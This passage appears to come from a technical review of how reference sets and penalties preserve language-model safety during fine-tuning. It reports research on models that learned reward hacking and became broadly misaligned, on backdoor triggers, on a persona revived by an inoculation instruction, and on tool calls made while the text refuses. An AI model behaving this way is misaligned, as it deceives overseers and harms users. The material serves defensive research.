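The chat examples hold g at zero, so training changes f and t instead. A developer who tests only in chat sees a perfect score. The output for code-formatted questions also falls, from 0.67 to 0.5, so the chat examples reduce the problem there too, but only partly, and don't move it from chat into code. Real models behaved similarly. After training on insecure code alone, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 20% of plain questions and 65% of versions that evoked coding, although those versions may have differed from the Python-string test.

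The last row suggests that developers could fix this by including good behaviour in the format of the task data, but that works only if they know which features the model has picked up. When Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation prompting, they found some features that would have been hard to guess. This method adds an instruction during training to make bad behaviour look requested, so that the model is less likely to generalise it.

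Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of distinctively formatted answers that fit Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 harmless examples. During training, they added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested in the distinctive format without that instruction, most of these models rarely or never called themselves Hitler, whereas models trained without it did so 31% of the time. Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

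The 31% and nearly 100% figures come from different test prompts, so the rise suggests but does not establish displacement, in which a safeguard makes one context worse than it would otherwise have been. The safeguard was also an added instruction, not a reference set.

### What carries over to a sound model

These experiments used good chat examples to counteract bad training data, but a reference set is usually meant to preserve a sound model while it trains on data that nobody intends to be harmful. Without data such as poisonous recipes or insecure code, the model may not learn any broad misbehaviour that could be confined to one context. For instance, GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers, with or without cues from their training prompts. The rates above are therefore weak evidence of how often a careful developer would see this failure.

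A loss computed only on chat examples doesn't directly penalize changes in behaviour in other formats. Developers also can't be sure that all their task data are sound, and Dubiński and colleagues still found misalignment in the code format when only 5% of the data was insecure code.

The results also cast some doubt on the interleaving method that Kaczér and colleagues tested, since it too mixes good examples into bad data. Models trained with it showed low rates of general misalignment, but they may be more misaligned in contexts closer to the task data. Dubiński and colleagues did not test KL penalties, so it is unclear whether a penalty computed on chat prompts would hide misalignment in the same way.

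### Chat-based safety training for models that learned to cheat

A similar split appeared in more realistic training at Anthropic. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes models trained with reinforcement learning in coding environments taken from the company's production training. The models learned to exploit flaws in how the tasks were scored and became misaligned more broadly. The researchers then gave them safety training based on human feedback, using chat-like prompts.

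According to Dubiński and colleagues, this training brought misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original effect remained in some agentic ones. The 70% is a share of the earlier misbehaviour, so a 20% rate could fall only to 14%. The test suite included realistic sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

This was also an attempt to repair a misaligned model. It is more relevant to ordinary practice than the recipe experiment because it used a common kind of safety training, and that training failed to reach a context in which many people use these models.

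Learning to cheat doesn't always make a model broadly misaligned. The forum post *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to exploit scoring in some contexts and sometimes found new exploits in unfamiliar environments, but generalised very little beyond seeking easy success.

### From English to other languages

Many models are much less safe in some languages than in others, even before fine-tuning. *Who Bridges Safety?* reports that attacks on the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 1.5% of the time in English and 48.6% in Swahili. Detecting a regression therefore requires comparing the fine-tuned model with the original in the same language.

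Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, made that comparison for six small models. They generated 1,000 harmless English examples, translated them into eight other languages, and fine-tuned each model on one language at a time. They then tested each model in English and in its fine-tuning language on 440 harmful requests, using translations that native speakers had checked. The table shows the share of harmful requests that two of the models carried out, at a milder and a stronger training setting.

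| Model and fine-tuning language | English test: before | English test: milder / stronger | Same-language test: before | Same-language test: milder / stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, Portuguese | 30.2% | 36.8% / 72.0% | 17.7% | 42.5% / 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B, Hindi | 30.2% | 44.8% / 76.8% | 16.6% | 43.3% / 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Portuguese | 34.5% | 42.1% / 49.5% | 13.2% | 25.9% / 25.8% |
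| Llama-3.2-1B, Hindi | 34.5% | 43.0% / 50.5% | 23.0% | 25.3% / 13.7% |

Testing only in English can understate or overstate how much fine-tuning in another language raises compliance with harmful requests in that language. With the milder setting, training Gemma in Portuguese raised compliance by 7 points in English and 25 in Portuguese. With the stronger setting, training Llama in Hindi raised compliance by 16 points in English but lowered it by 9 in Hindi. English-only testing would be most misleading for the larger Gemma-3-4B. Fine-tuning it in other languages generally made it comply with fewer harmful English requests, yet the version trained in Portuguese complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as before.

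These increases in compliance are regressions by the definition used here, although they may partly reflect greater competence. Before fine-tuning, the models usually complied less in other languages than in English, and Hawkins and colleagues note that fine-tuning may have improved the quality of their answers in those languages. None of the models had a reference set, so the study shows which regressions an English set would need to prevent, but not whether it could prevent them.

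In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) come closer to testing how well English safety data carry over to other languages. They took two Llama models that other developers had modified to stop refusing, and trained them to prefer refusals over harmful answers. The harm categories were the same in every language. The table shows attack success in English, which was in all three training sets, and in Slovenian, which was only in the twelve-language set.

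| Version | 8B: English | 8B: Slovenian | 70B: English | 70B: Slovenian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.60% | 33.65% | 3.29% | 7.43% |
| Refusals removed | 74.71% | 58.21% | 81.14% | 73.29% |
| Trained in English only | 0.94% | 2.09% | 0.05% | 19.80% |
| Trained in six widely used languages | 0.57% | 3.07% | 0.43% | 11.14% |
| Trained in all twelve languages | 1.21% | 1.82% | 0.00% | 1.47% |

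English training transferred well on the 8B model and left it far safer in Slovenian than the original. On the 70B model, it removed most of the damage, but attack success in Slovenian remained 12 points above the original model's, even though the English results were almost perfect. Slovak showed the same pattern, with attack success at 13.54% compared with 2.43% for the original. Adding German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese to the training narrowed the Slovenian gap but did not close it.

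The twelve-language set had twelve times as many examples as the English set, so size may explain part of its advantage. The experiment also restored refusals that had been deliberately removed, which may be easier or harder than preserving them during fine-tuning. Even so, the contrast between the two models suggests that a set that works across languages on a small model may not do so on a larger one.

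Shared internal features may explain why English refusals often spread to other languages. *Who Bridges Safety?* identifies connections between neurons that a model uses to refuse harmful requests in both English and another language. Replacing the activity of those neurons in Qwen3-8B with its average on harmless prompts raised attack success across nine other languages from 32.5% to 91.7%. Doing the same to an equal number of random connections had almost no effect. Languages that shared more of these connections with English also tended to be safer to begin with.

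Averages over languages can hide regressions, as well as weaknesses the model had before training. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), supervised safety training reduced Qwen3-8B's average attack success rate across eight languages from 21.7% to 17.1% on one benchmark. The rate in Swahili stayed at about 95%, while the rate in Javanese rose from 19.7% to 35.9%. On a second benchmark, the Javanese rate fell slightly, from 18.0% to 16.6%, so the increase may depend on the particular prompts.

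### From chat to tools

Models inherit a similar gap in tool use. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five unmodified chat models the same harmful requests both in chat and with access to tools, such as one for making wire transfers. They used fixed rules to classify tool calls as unsafe. Command R 7B made unsafe calls for 10% of the requests it had refused in chat, the lowest share of the five, and Qwen3-14B had the highest at 52%. Command R's figure is low partly because it rarely used tools at all, calling one for only 11% of harmful requests.

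Fine-tuning can then make matters worse. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* compared three models before and after training on harmless web-browsing tasks.

| Model | Harmful web tasks carried out: before / after | Harmful web tasks refused: before / after | Harmless web tasks completed: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% / 61.9% | 31.8% / 7.9% | 2.4% / 22.4% |
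| GLM-4-9B | 27.0% / 54.0% | 3.2% / 4.8% | 5.5% / 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.3% / 57.1% | 3.2% / 12.7% | 3.0% / 7.3% |

All three models carried out far more harmful tasks, but apparently for different reasons. Llama lost most of its refusals. Qwen refused more often than before but still completed four times as many harmful tasks, presumably because it had become better at operating websites. The original Qwen model had failed to complete more than four-fifths of the harmful tasks without refusing them, so its apparent safety came mostly from incompetence. Anchoring it to its original refusals would have preserved very little protection. A developer in this position needs examples of refusals in web tasks from a source other than the starting model.

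A larger commercial model also became less likely to refuse. After fine-tuning on harmless coding tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 3.2% of harmful coding tasks, down from 19.9%, and carried out 77.8%, up from 50.2%. These runs had no reference set either.

There is some direct evidence that refusals written for chat can affect tool calls. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) fine-tuned seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. None of the training examples contained a tool call. They tested each model on 296 other harmful requests, each with a web address, and recorded whether the model tried to fetch the page.

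Harmful calls fell by 19.6 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B, 54.8 on Hermes-3 and 61.5 on Mistral-Nemo-12B. These models still made at least 94.9% of the calls needed for harmless requests, so they had not simply stopped using the tool. But the rates of harmful calls started at 70% to 90%, so even the best of these models would still fetch the page for more than a quarter of the harmful requests.

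None of the other four models gave a clear result: one also made fewer harmless calls, one repeated tool-call tokens, and two stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests. Because the study used only one training run per model, it shows that spillover from chat to tools is possible but not that developers can rely on it.

Nawal and colleagues also found that the original models wrote a refusal in the same turn as 33.6% of their harmful calls. A test based only on the text would have counted those responses as safe. Counting only the calls can also mislead, because Mistral-7B rarely fetched the page but gave a harmful answer from its own knowledge 64.5% of the time when it didn't.

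Safety examples that involve tools may be more dependable. *AgentAlign* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on data built from sequences of agent actions produced large safety gains in three model families on AgentHarm, a test of harmful agent tasks. The models generally remained about as helpful or became slightly more so.

### Longer conversations

Most of the reference sets described so far consist of single requests and responses. A penalty on such a set does not directly constrain later replies in a conversation, which depend on everything the user and the model have already written. Latif and colleagues' safety prompt raised the same problem.

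Replies tend to become less safe as conversations continue. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested models in 4,000 conversations with users who said they intended to treat themselves. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe response, 61.4% later included an unsafe one. The figure ranged from 24.4% for Grok 4.3 to 96.2% for the worst model. Models that were safer on the first turn were usually safer later too, but the order reversed in four of the 28 pairs of models. These results show weaknesses in the models as released rather than regressions.

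*JMedEthicBench* (2026) suggests that specialised fine-tuning may create extra vulnerabilities. In its Japanese medical conversations, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. Models specialised for medicine did worse, scoring below 4.0 by the third turn. Establishing that fine-tuning caused the difference would require comparing each model with its own starting version. There seems to be no published comparison, over several turns, between a model fine-tuned with a single-turn reference set and its starting model.

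## How large a reference set needs to be

Covering every language, format and conversation length in which a model might regress could take far more examples than most developers have. Developers can use probability theory to calculate how many examples they need to include a given category, but they can only find out by experiment how many they need to prevent regression in it. Published results range from a single example to several thousand.

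### The chance of missing a stratum

Suppose a developer draws n examples at random from a large source, and some stratum makes up a share p of that source. Each draw misses the stratum with probability 1 − p, so the whole set misses it with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a stratum has a 0.5% share, the chance that a random reference set of 300 contains no examples from it is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%. Solving 0.995ⁿ = 0.05 and rounding up shows that a 95% chance of getting at least one example takes 598 draws.

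| Stratum's share of the source | Chance that 300 examples miss it | Draws for a 95% chance of one example | Draws for a 95% chance of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 149 | about 780 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 | about 1,570 |
| 0.5% | 22% | 598 | about 3,140 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 2,995 | about 15,700 |

A real source has many rare strata. If 20 of them have a 0.5% share each, a random set of 300 misses four or five of them on average, and the chance that it includes all 20 is below 1%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 1,200 draws.

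These shares describe the source, which may differ greatly from what users type. A public safety dataset written in English has no Hindi requests, however many examples the developer draws from it. A developer who already knows that Hindi matters should collect Hindi examples directly. Random sampling is more useful for strata that nobody has thought to label.

### Estimating how much a sample has missed

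A developer can't look up the share of requests that belong to unknown types, but a random sample gives an indirect estimate. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If N₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once in a sample of n examples, the Good–Turing estimate is

$$\text{share of requests of unseen types} \approx \frac{N_1}{n}$$

This is because removing an example from the sample leaves its type uncovered only if that type occurred once. N₁/n is therefore the share of examples whose type the rest of the sample would not have covered.

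Suppose a developer draws 20 harmful requests from chat logs. Seven concern malware, five fraud, three weapons and two privacy, while stalking, self-harm and election interference occur once each. Dividing the number of types that occur once by the number of requests gives 3/20, so an estimated 15% or so of harmful requests belong to none of these seven types. The sample is so small that this estimate is very rough, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

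The answer also depends on how the developer defines a type. If the developer split malware into ransomware, keyloggers and so on, and divided the other subjects similarly, 11 types might occur only once among the same 20 requests, and the estimate would be 55%. Using the single label "harmful request" would make it zero. The developer should therefore define the types before calculating the estimate, and should separate requests that the model might plausibly treat differently.

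The developer should make the estimate on raw requests, before editing them into a reference set. Removing near-duplicates tends to increase the number of types that occur once. Balancing the set at ten examples per type reduces that number to zero, even if the set omits half of what users ask. The estimate measures only how common unseen requests are, so a 1% unseen share could still include the requests that would do the most harm.

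### How dimensions multiply

A set that covers 12 harm categories in English chat needs 12 kinds of example. Suppose the developer also wants five languages, three formats (chat, code and tool calls) and two response types (refusing a harmful request and helping with a similar harmless one). The number of combinations, or cells, is then

$$12 \times 5 \times 3 \times 2 = 360$$

Ten examples for each of the 360 cells would make 3,600. Separating single requests from longer conversations would double that to 7,200. Assigning 500 examples to cells uniformly at random would leave about 90 cells empty.

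One example per cell wouldn't guarantee protection either. If all cells are weighted equally, an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats still allows 3.6 nats in one cell, provided the divergence in the others is zero. A model can also learn the one example without learning the rule behind it, as in the colour experiment, where protection began to spread with five triggers but not with one.

Requests within a cell can also differ in ways that matter. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, and others on the same requests phrased as instructions, such as "Write a guide to breaking into a house." The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often. Both phrasings would belong to the same cell here, since they share a harm category, language, format and response type.

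Spillover may make many of the cells unnecessary. Suppose the linear approximation holds and each prompt's gradient is the sum of four parts, one each for the category, language, format and response type. Then holding the outputs fixed on 19 cells would hold them fixed on all 360. Those 19 are a starting cell and every cell that differs from it in only one feature (1 + 11 + 4 + 2 + 1).

Real models are less orderly than this. Models trained on insecure code and good chat became misaligned mainly in particular formats, and a model can correct users about geography while agreeing with their mistakes in mathematics. The number of examples a set needs therefore lies between these extremes, and a developer can find it only by testing combinations that the set leaves out.

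### What happens as safety data increase

In the best-known early experiment on size, Bianchi and colleagues (2023) added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca. Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. With 2,000, the model was overly cautious in responding to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. The LLaMA and Falcon models they used had no prior safety training, so the experiment shows how many examples it takes to teach refusals rather than to preserve them.

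Pham and colleagues later added 50 to 1,000 examples from the same safety data to 20,000 examples from Alpaca. The table shows attack success on Llama-2-7B with randomly chosen safety examples, using harmful prompts strengthened with attack techniques. The last column gives the average fall from the row above.

| Safety examples | Attack success | Fall per 100 added examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 58% | – |
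| 50 | 50.7% | about 15 points |
| 100 | 38.7% | 24 points |
| 150 | 27.4% | 23 points |
| 250 | 14.4% | 13 points |
| 350 | 10.5% | 4 points |
| 500 | 8.7% | 1 point |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 0.3 points |

Most of the benefit came from the first 250 examples, which made up just over 1% of the training data. Refusals of harmless prompts rose as the set grew, so the last few hundred examples bought little safety at an increasing cost. (The paper's abstract credits a 41% reduction in harmfulness to 0.05% additional data. The matching result used 100 examples, which is 0.5%.)

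A model that is already safe probably needs fewer reference examples. With 50 random examples, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3 scored 1.28 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 4, while the base version scored 2.09. The base version still scored 1.80 with 100 examples. Pham and colleagues don't give scores for these two models without safety examples, so the reference set may not explain all of the difference.

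Both series kept the task data at 20,000 examples, so the number of safety examples and their share of training rose together. The number limits how many kinds of request the set can include, while the share determines how strongly replay counteracts the task data. A rule such as "add 5%" ties the number of safety examples to the size of the task data, giving 50 for a task with 1,000 examples but 5,000 for a task with 100,000.

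The amount of harm in the task data also matters. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined 100 safety examples with 1,000 task examples, some of them harmful. As the harmful share rose from 5% to 25%, the rate of harmful responses rose from 3.1% to 37.5% when the safety examples were simply mixed in. With a KL penalty on the same number of safety examples and a step that removed conflicting parts of the task gradient, the rate rose only from 3.3% to 4.2%. In a separate test of set size, ten examples were nearly enough with the KL loss, whereas training on the refusal text needed at least 100. However, the safety examples and test requests both came from BeaverTails, so ten examples may be too few for a wider range of requests.

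Methods that repair a model after fine-tuning can also work with small sets. *LSSF* (2026) uses safety examples to calibrate a correction to the model's weights. On a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned on Yahoo Answers, performance peaked at 64 examples and changed little with more. The number needed can depend heavily on how the developer chooses the examples. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), 700 examples chosen by one method made reasoning models about as safe as the full pool of 40,000 did, while a set chosen by a language-model judge needed 5,616 examples for similar results.

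Many other sizes in the literature were never compared with alternatives. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used 500 stored examples and tested no other number. Du and colleagues added 1,000, which helped, but that doesn't show whether 200 would have done as well.

### From 30 to 1,000 training prompts

Latif and colleagues' GRPO runs with more prompts mostly produced safer models. The table compares each run with the untrained VibeThinker-3B, whose unsafe rate was 15.4%.

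| Training prompts | Unsafe responses | Difference from the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21.3% | +5.9 points |
| 50 | 23.7% | +8.3 points |
| 100 | 19.5% | +4.1 points |
| 500 | 17.4% | +2.0 points |
| 800 | 16.6% | +1.2 points |
| 1,000 | 15.2% | −0.2 points |

The researchers warn against treating this series as a controlled comparison, and they don't document whether the runs had the same training budget or random seed. This weakens what otherwise looks like strong evidence for larger sets, despite the rise between 30 and 50. Even the largest set only returned the model to about where it had started.

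Repetition may explain much of the trend. GRPO scores each response against the others to the same prompt, so if all eight responses are equally good or equally bad, the model learns nothing from the rewards. In a run of 300 steps with eight prompts per step, the model sees each prompt about 80 times if the set has 30 prompts, but only two or three times if it has 1,000. Latif and colleagues suggest that the small sets ran out of prompts whose responses still differed in quality, although they didn't measure how often this happened.

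The anchored evolution-strategies run from the same study is a counterexample, because it reached 9.9% with just 30 prompts. But it generated 90,000 responses during training, while GRPO generated 19,200 with 1,000 prompts. The number of prompts evidently means little unless we also know the method and the amount of training.

### Repairing a model with one example

*Safety at One Shot*, by Zhang et al., makes the strongest case that size hardly matters. They damaged several safety-trained models by fine-tuning them, then trained each one for ten passes on a single example in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the model refuses in two sentences.

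| Model and earlier fine-tuning | Attack success at the start | After fine-tuning | After the one-example repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 100 harmful examples | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B, 100 harmful examples | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 100 harmful examples | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmless database queries | 1.5% | 18.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B, harmless database queries | 23.6% | 34.5% | 17.0% |
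| Qwen2.5-7B, harmless database queries | 12.1% | 27.0% | 9.7% |

The repair barely affected scores on the database task. It also worked on models that had learned to give harmful answers when a prompt contained a secret trigger. In this case, protection extended beyond the context the repair example covered. The example had no trigger, but attack success with the trigger on Llama fell from 92.7% to 0.0%.

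Refusals in one harm category also reduced attack success across many others, but unevenly. After harmful training, one version of Llama-2 had an attack success rate of 95.2%. A single refusal about illegal activity lowered it to 0.6%, one about malware to 16.4%, and one about financial advice to 15.2%. Three refusals of more general requests, each tested separately, lowered it to 0.0%, 0.0% and 0.3%.

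Zhang et al. explain these results by looking at the gradient for each weight matrix. A standard technique called singular value decomposition writes that gradient, G, as a sum of simple parts in order of size:

$$G = \sigma_1 u_1v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2v_2^\top + \cdots$$

The share of the gradient in the largest k parts is the sum of their σ² divided by the sum for all parts. For the safety gradients, the largest 20 parts held 86% on Llama-2 and 92% to 95% on the other three models, so the gradients are approximately low-rank. The researchers then compared the directions from one general refusal with those from the average gradient over the candidate set of 256 refusals. The overlap scores were between 0.75 and 0.94, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means complete overlap. If one refusal pushes the weights in almost the same directions as all 256 do, adding the other 255 to the reference set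 contributes little.

The low rank is not very surprising. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of one rank-one term per token, so any short example gives a low-rank gradient, whatever its subject. The overlap between examples is better evidence that a small reference set can be enough, but it shows only that these refusals resemble one another, not that training on them also teaches honesty or careful tool use.

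Other researchers dispute the idea that safety occupies a small, separate part of a model. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, call this idea contested and cite evidence that no linear boundary separates safety updates from capability updates. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cite several studies that found multiple safety directions, or a representation spread beyond a single direction.

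*Safety at One Shot* also used a narrow set of tests. It measured safety with HEx-PHI and AdvBench, two sets of harmful requests, and ability with database queries, mathematics, dialogue summaries, general knowledge and open-ended questions. The tests did not cover over-refusal, software agents, sycophancy or emergent misalignment.

Over-refusal is the most serious omission, because every repaired model in the table refused more harmful requests than its starting model had. When the researchers applied too strong a safety correction directly to the weights, the model began to reject harmless requests. In one successful repair example, the user asks to be told something bad and the model replies that it doesn't understand, which isn't a clear refusal. Training on that exchange still brought attack success on Llama-3.1-8B to 0.0%. The model may have recovered its old judgement or become more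 evasive, and attack success doesn't show which.

"One example" also understates the data involved. The researchers selected that example from 256 candidates in 11 harm categories by comparing the repaired model with the starting model on harmful requests. And they were repairing safety, which is easier than preserving it while the task data are still changing the model. The result is good evidence that a few examples can restore refusals of plain harmful requests, but it doesn't show how large a reference set must be to preserve safe behaviour more broadly.

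### Sizing rules

Three rules follow from sampling theory and counting. They concern what a set includes, so they hold for any model.

- To have a 95% chance of including a stratum, divide 3 by its share of the source and draw that many examples. For ten examples, divide 16 by the share. Both rules assume random draws.
- Before balancing the set, apply the Good–Turing estimate to a random sample of real requests. If 25 types occur once in a sample of 500, about 5% of requests belong to types the sample lacks. Collect more if that is too many.
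- Multiply out the dimensions before collecting anything. If the budget can't fill every cell, include every language, format, category and response type at least once, and keep some of the missing combinations for testing. The inclusion follows from counting, but protection of the missing combinations depends on spillover.

The experiments support more tentative rules, mostly for refusals of English chat requests by models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

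- For replay alongside about 20,000 harmless task examples, 250 to 500 varied safety examples are a reasonable start. The results of Pham and colleagues flatten in that range, and those of Bianchi and colleagues broadly agree. How to divide them among strata is a separate decision.
- With a penalty on output probabilities or hidden states, tens of examples may be enough for requests similar to those in the set. The evidence comes from Yi and colleagues and from the work on anchoring final hidden states, both of which took reference and test requests from BeaverTails.
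- Measure over-refusal at every size. Both series that added refusals to Alpaca found that larger sets made models refuse more harmless prompts, so a falling attack success rate is not enough reason to keep adding them.
- When comparing sizes, keep the number of training steps and the total weight on safety constant. Otherwise a larger set may look better only because the model trained longer or the penalty was stronger. The GRPO series shows how hard the results are to interpret without this control.

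## Which examples to include and how to weight them

Two reference sets of 500 examples can protect very different behaviour, depending on which requests they contain and how much each one counts in the loss. A random draw from a safety dataset reproduces that dataset's imbalances. In stratified sampling, the developer sorts the available examples into groups, then decides how many to take from each.

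### What to stratify by

Harm category is the usual starting point, because public safety data cover some harms much more thoroughly than others. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) cites a finding that some categories receive over three times as much coverage as others in safety fine-tuning datasets. It also measured how much computation an attacker needs to break a safety-trained version of Qwen3-4B. The amount varied about fivefold between categories, with harassment and bullying at one end and cybercrime at the other. The paper suggests uneven training data as the likely cause but didn't test this.

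The type of response in each example also matters. Pham and colleagues used a classifier to sort their pool of stored examples into four types: refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, and answers to harmless requests. All came from a dataset meant to teach safe behaviour, but some train a model to over-refuse. In one, the user asks for research on Kentucky's laws about store robberies, and the stored response warns that robbery is a serious crime. A developer who samples without checking response types will include some of these over-refusals.

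The reference set needs separate strata for language and format because regularizing on English chat often doesn't protect the model's behavior in other languages or in tool calls. Covering every combination of language, format, harm category and response type is usually too expensive. A developer can instead set a minimum number of examples for each language and format, then balance harm categories and response types within the larger groups.

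### Dividing 500 examples among three strata

Suppose 90% of the harmful requests a model receives are English chat, 9% are Hindi chat and 1% involve tools. After a trial fine-tuning run without a reference set, the model carries out 2% of the English chat requests, 10% of the Hindi chat requests and 40% of the requests involving tools, or 3.1% overall.

Proportional allocation follows the shares and gives 450, 45 and 5 examples. Equal allocation gives about 167 each. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, minimizes the error in an estimate of the overall failure rate. If stratum s has share W and failure rate p, it receives

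$$n_s = n\,\frac{W_s\sigma_s}{\sum_t W_t\sigma_t}, \qquad \sigma_s=\sqrt{p_s(1-p_s)}$$

Here σ, the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail result, is 0.14, 0.30 and 0.49 in the three strata. Multiplying each value by its stratum's share gives 0.126, 0.027 and 0.0049, so the 500 examples divide into about 399, 85 and 16.

The table compares the allocations for two uses of the 500 examples. The standard errors apply if the developer uses the examples to measure failure rates. If the examples instead form a reference set with an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats, the last column gives the Pinsker limit on how far the harmful rate could change for tool requests like those in the set.

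| Allocation | English / Hindi / tools | Standard error, overall | Standard error, tools | Limit on change, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 450 / 45 / 5 | 0.75 points | 22 points | 71 points |
| Neyman | 399 / 85 / 16 | 0.71 points | 12 points | 40 points |
| Equal | 167 / 167 / 167 | 1.00 points | 3.8 points | 12 points |

Neyman allocation gives the best estimate of the average failure rate, but it does little to improve the estimate for tool requests. Tool requests fail twenty times as often as English chat but contribute only 0.4 percentage points to the overall rate of 3.1%, so an error in their failure rate hardly affects the average. Users who make tool requests still face a 40% failure rate, however rare such requests are.

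Giving all three strata the same standard error of 2.6 points would take 28, 129 and 343 examples. The overall error would then rise to 2.4 points, more than three times the minimum. Before choosing an allocation, a developer therefore has to decide whether the average or the weakest stratum matters more.

Neyman's formula also requires failure rates, which the developer must estimate from a pilot sample. If the pilot contains only five tool requests, there is an 8% chance that the model handles all five safely. The estimated σ would then be zero, and the formula would assign no examples to the stratum that needs them most. Setting a minimum number of examples per stratum prevents this.

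Weights can correct some of the imbalance in a set that already exists. Instead of averaging over all examples, the developer averages within each stratum and chooses a weight w for each average:

$$L_{\text{ref}} = \sum_s w_s\,\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i\in s} D_i$$

If each stratum has equal weight, five tool examples have as much total influence as 450 English ones. But the model still trains on only five tool requests and could memorize them without becoming safer on others. Raising a stratum's weight makes training protect it more strongly, but covering more of the stratum requires more, and more varied, examples.

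### Choosing refusals across harm categories

Pham and colleagues tested stratified selection in the set-size experiments described earlier, which also appeared in the EMNLP 2025 industry track as *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget*. They had a language model label each safety example with one or more harm categories, then drew equal numbers of examples from each category. Their behaviour-aware version first keeps only the examples that refuse harmful requests.

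They also tried two ways of ranking the refusals within a category, both using embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text. One picks the refusals closest to the category's average embedding, and the other picks those most similar to labelled examples from a second dataset. The table gives harmfulness scores for Llama-2-7B on a scale from 0 to 4. Without safety examples, the score was 2.37.

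| Selection | 50 examples | 100 | 150 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.16 | 1.84 | 1.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Equal numbers per category | 2.13 | 1.82 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Equal numbers, refusals only | 2.07 | 1.59 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Refusals nearest the category average | 2.09 | 1.48 | 1.20 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Refusals most like a second dataset | 2.06 | 1.39 | 1.44 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.52 |

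The paper's headline 41% reduction in harmfulness matches the drop from 2.37 to 1.39 with 100 examples in the last row. Selecting the same number at random reduced harmfulness by 22%, so careful selection accounts for a little under half of the 41% reduction.

Even that may be an overstatement, because the method in the last row makes one fixed selection at each size, and its score got slightly worse when the set grew from 100 to 150 examples. The first three rows are more reliable because they average repeated draws. With 100 examples, balancing categories made almost no difference, while restricting the set to refusals helped more. With 500 examples, random selection was nearly as good as any other method.

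The methods that pick typical refusals may reduce variety within each category. With 1,000 examples, choosing refusals near the category average was slightly worse than choosing at random. Choosing equal numbers of refusals from each category also beat random selection on four other models, for instance by 1.01 to 1.21 on Mistral with 50 examples.

These scores average over all harm categories, so they don't show whether the weakest category improved. The test prompts come from BeaverTails, which also supplied the definitions for the category labels, so the experiment shows only that balancing a known list of harms helps somewhat on that list. Choosing only refusals also leaves out the harmless examples that limited over-refusal in the replay experiments.

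### Choosing examples that a misaligned model finds unlikely

Kaczér and colleagues select harmless examples according to how well they distinguish an aligned model from misaligned ones. For a question q with an answer a of T tokens, they compute each model's average loss per token:

$$\ell_\theta(q,a) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P_\theta(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

The exponential of this loss is the perplexity, which is high when a model finds the answer surprising. They average the loss over several deliberately misaligned models and compare it with the aligned model's loss:

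$$s = \frac{\bar{\ell}_{\text{misaligned}} - \ell_{\text{aligned}}}{\ell_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon}$$

Examples with the highest scores go into the training data. Without the small constant ε, an answer with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 would score 0.5, while a very short answer with losses of 0.03 and 0.01 would score 2, even though its losses differ by only 0.02. If ε is 0.1, the scores become 0.45 and 0.18, so the short answer no longer ranks first.

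Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals, because misaligned models often fail to refuse. Including them made the fine-tuned model give more incoherent answers to ordinary questions. The researchers therefore removed any answer with a word such as "sorry", "apologize" or "cannot" among its first ten words. Adding the remaining high-scoring answers, numbering 5% of the task data, cut general misalignment in the 7B model by 94% on average.

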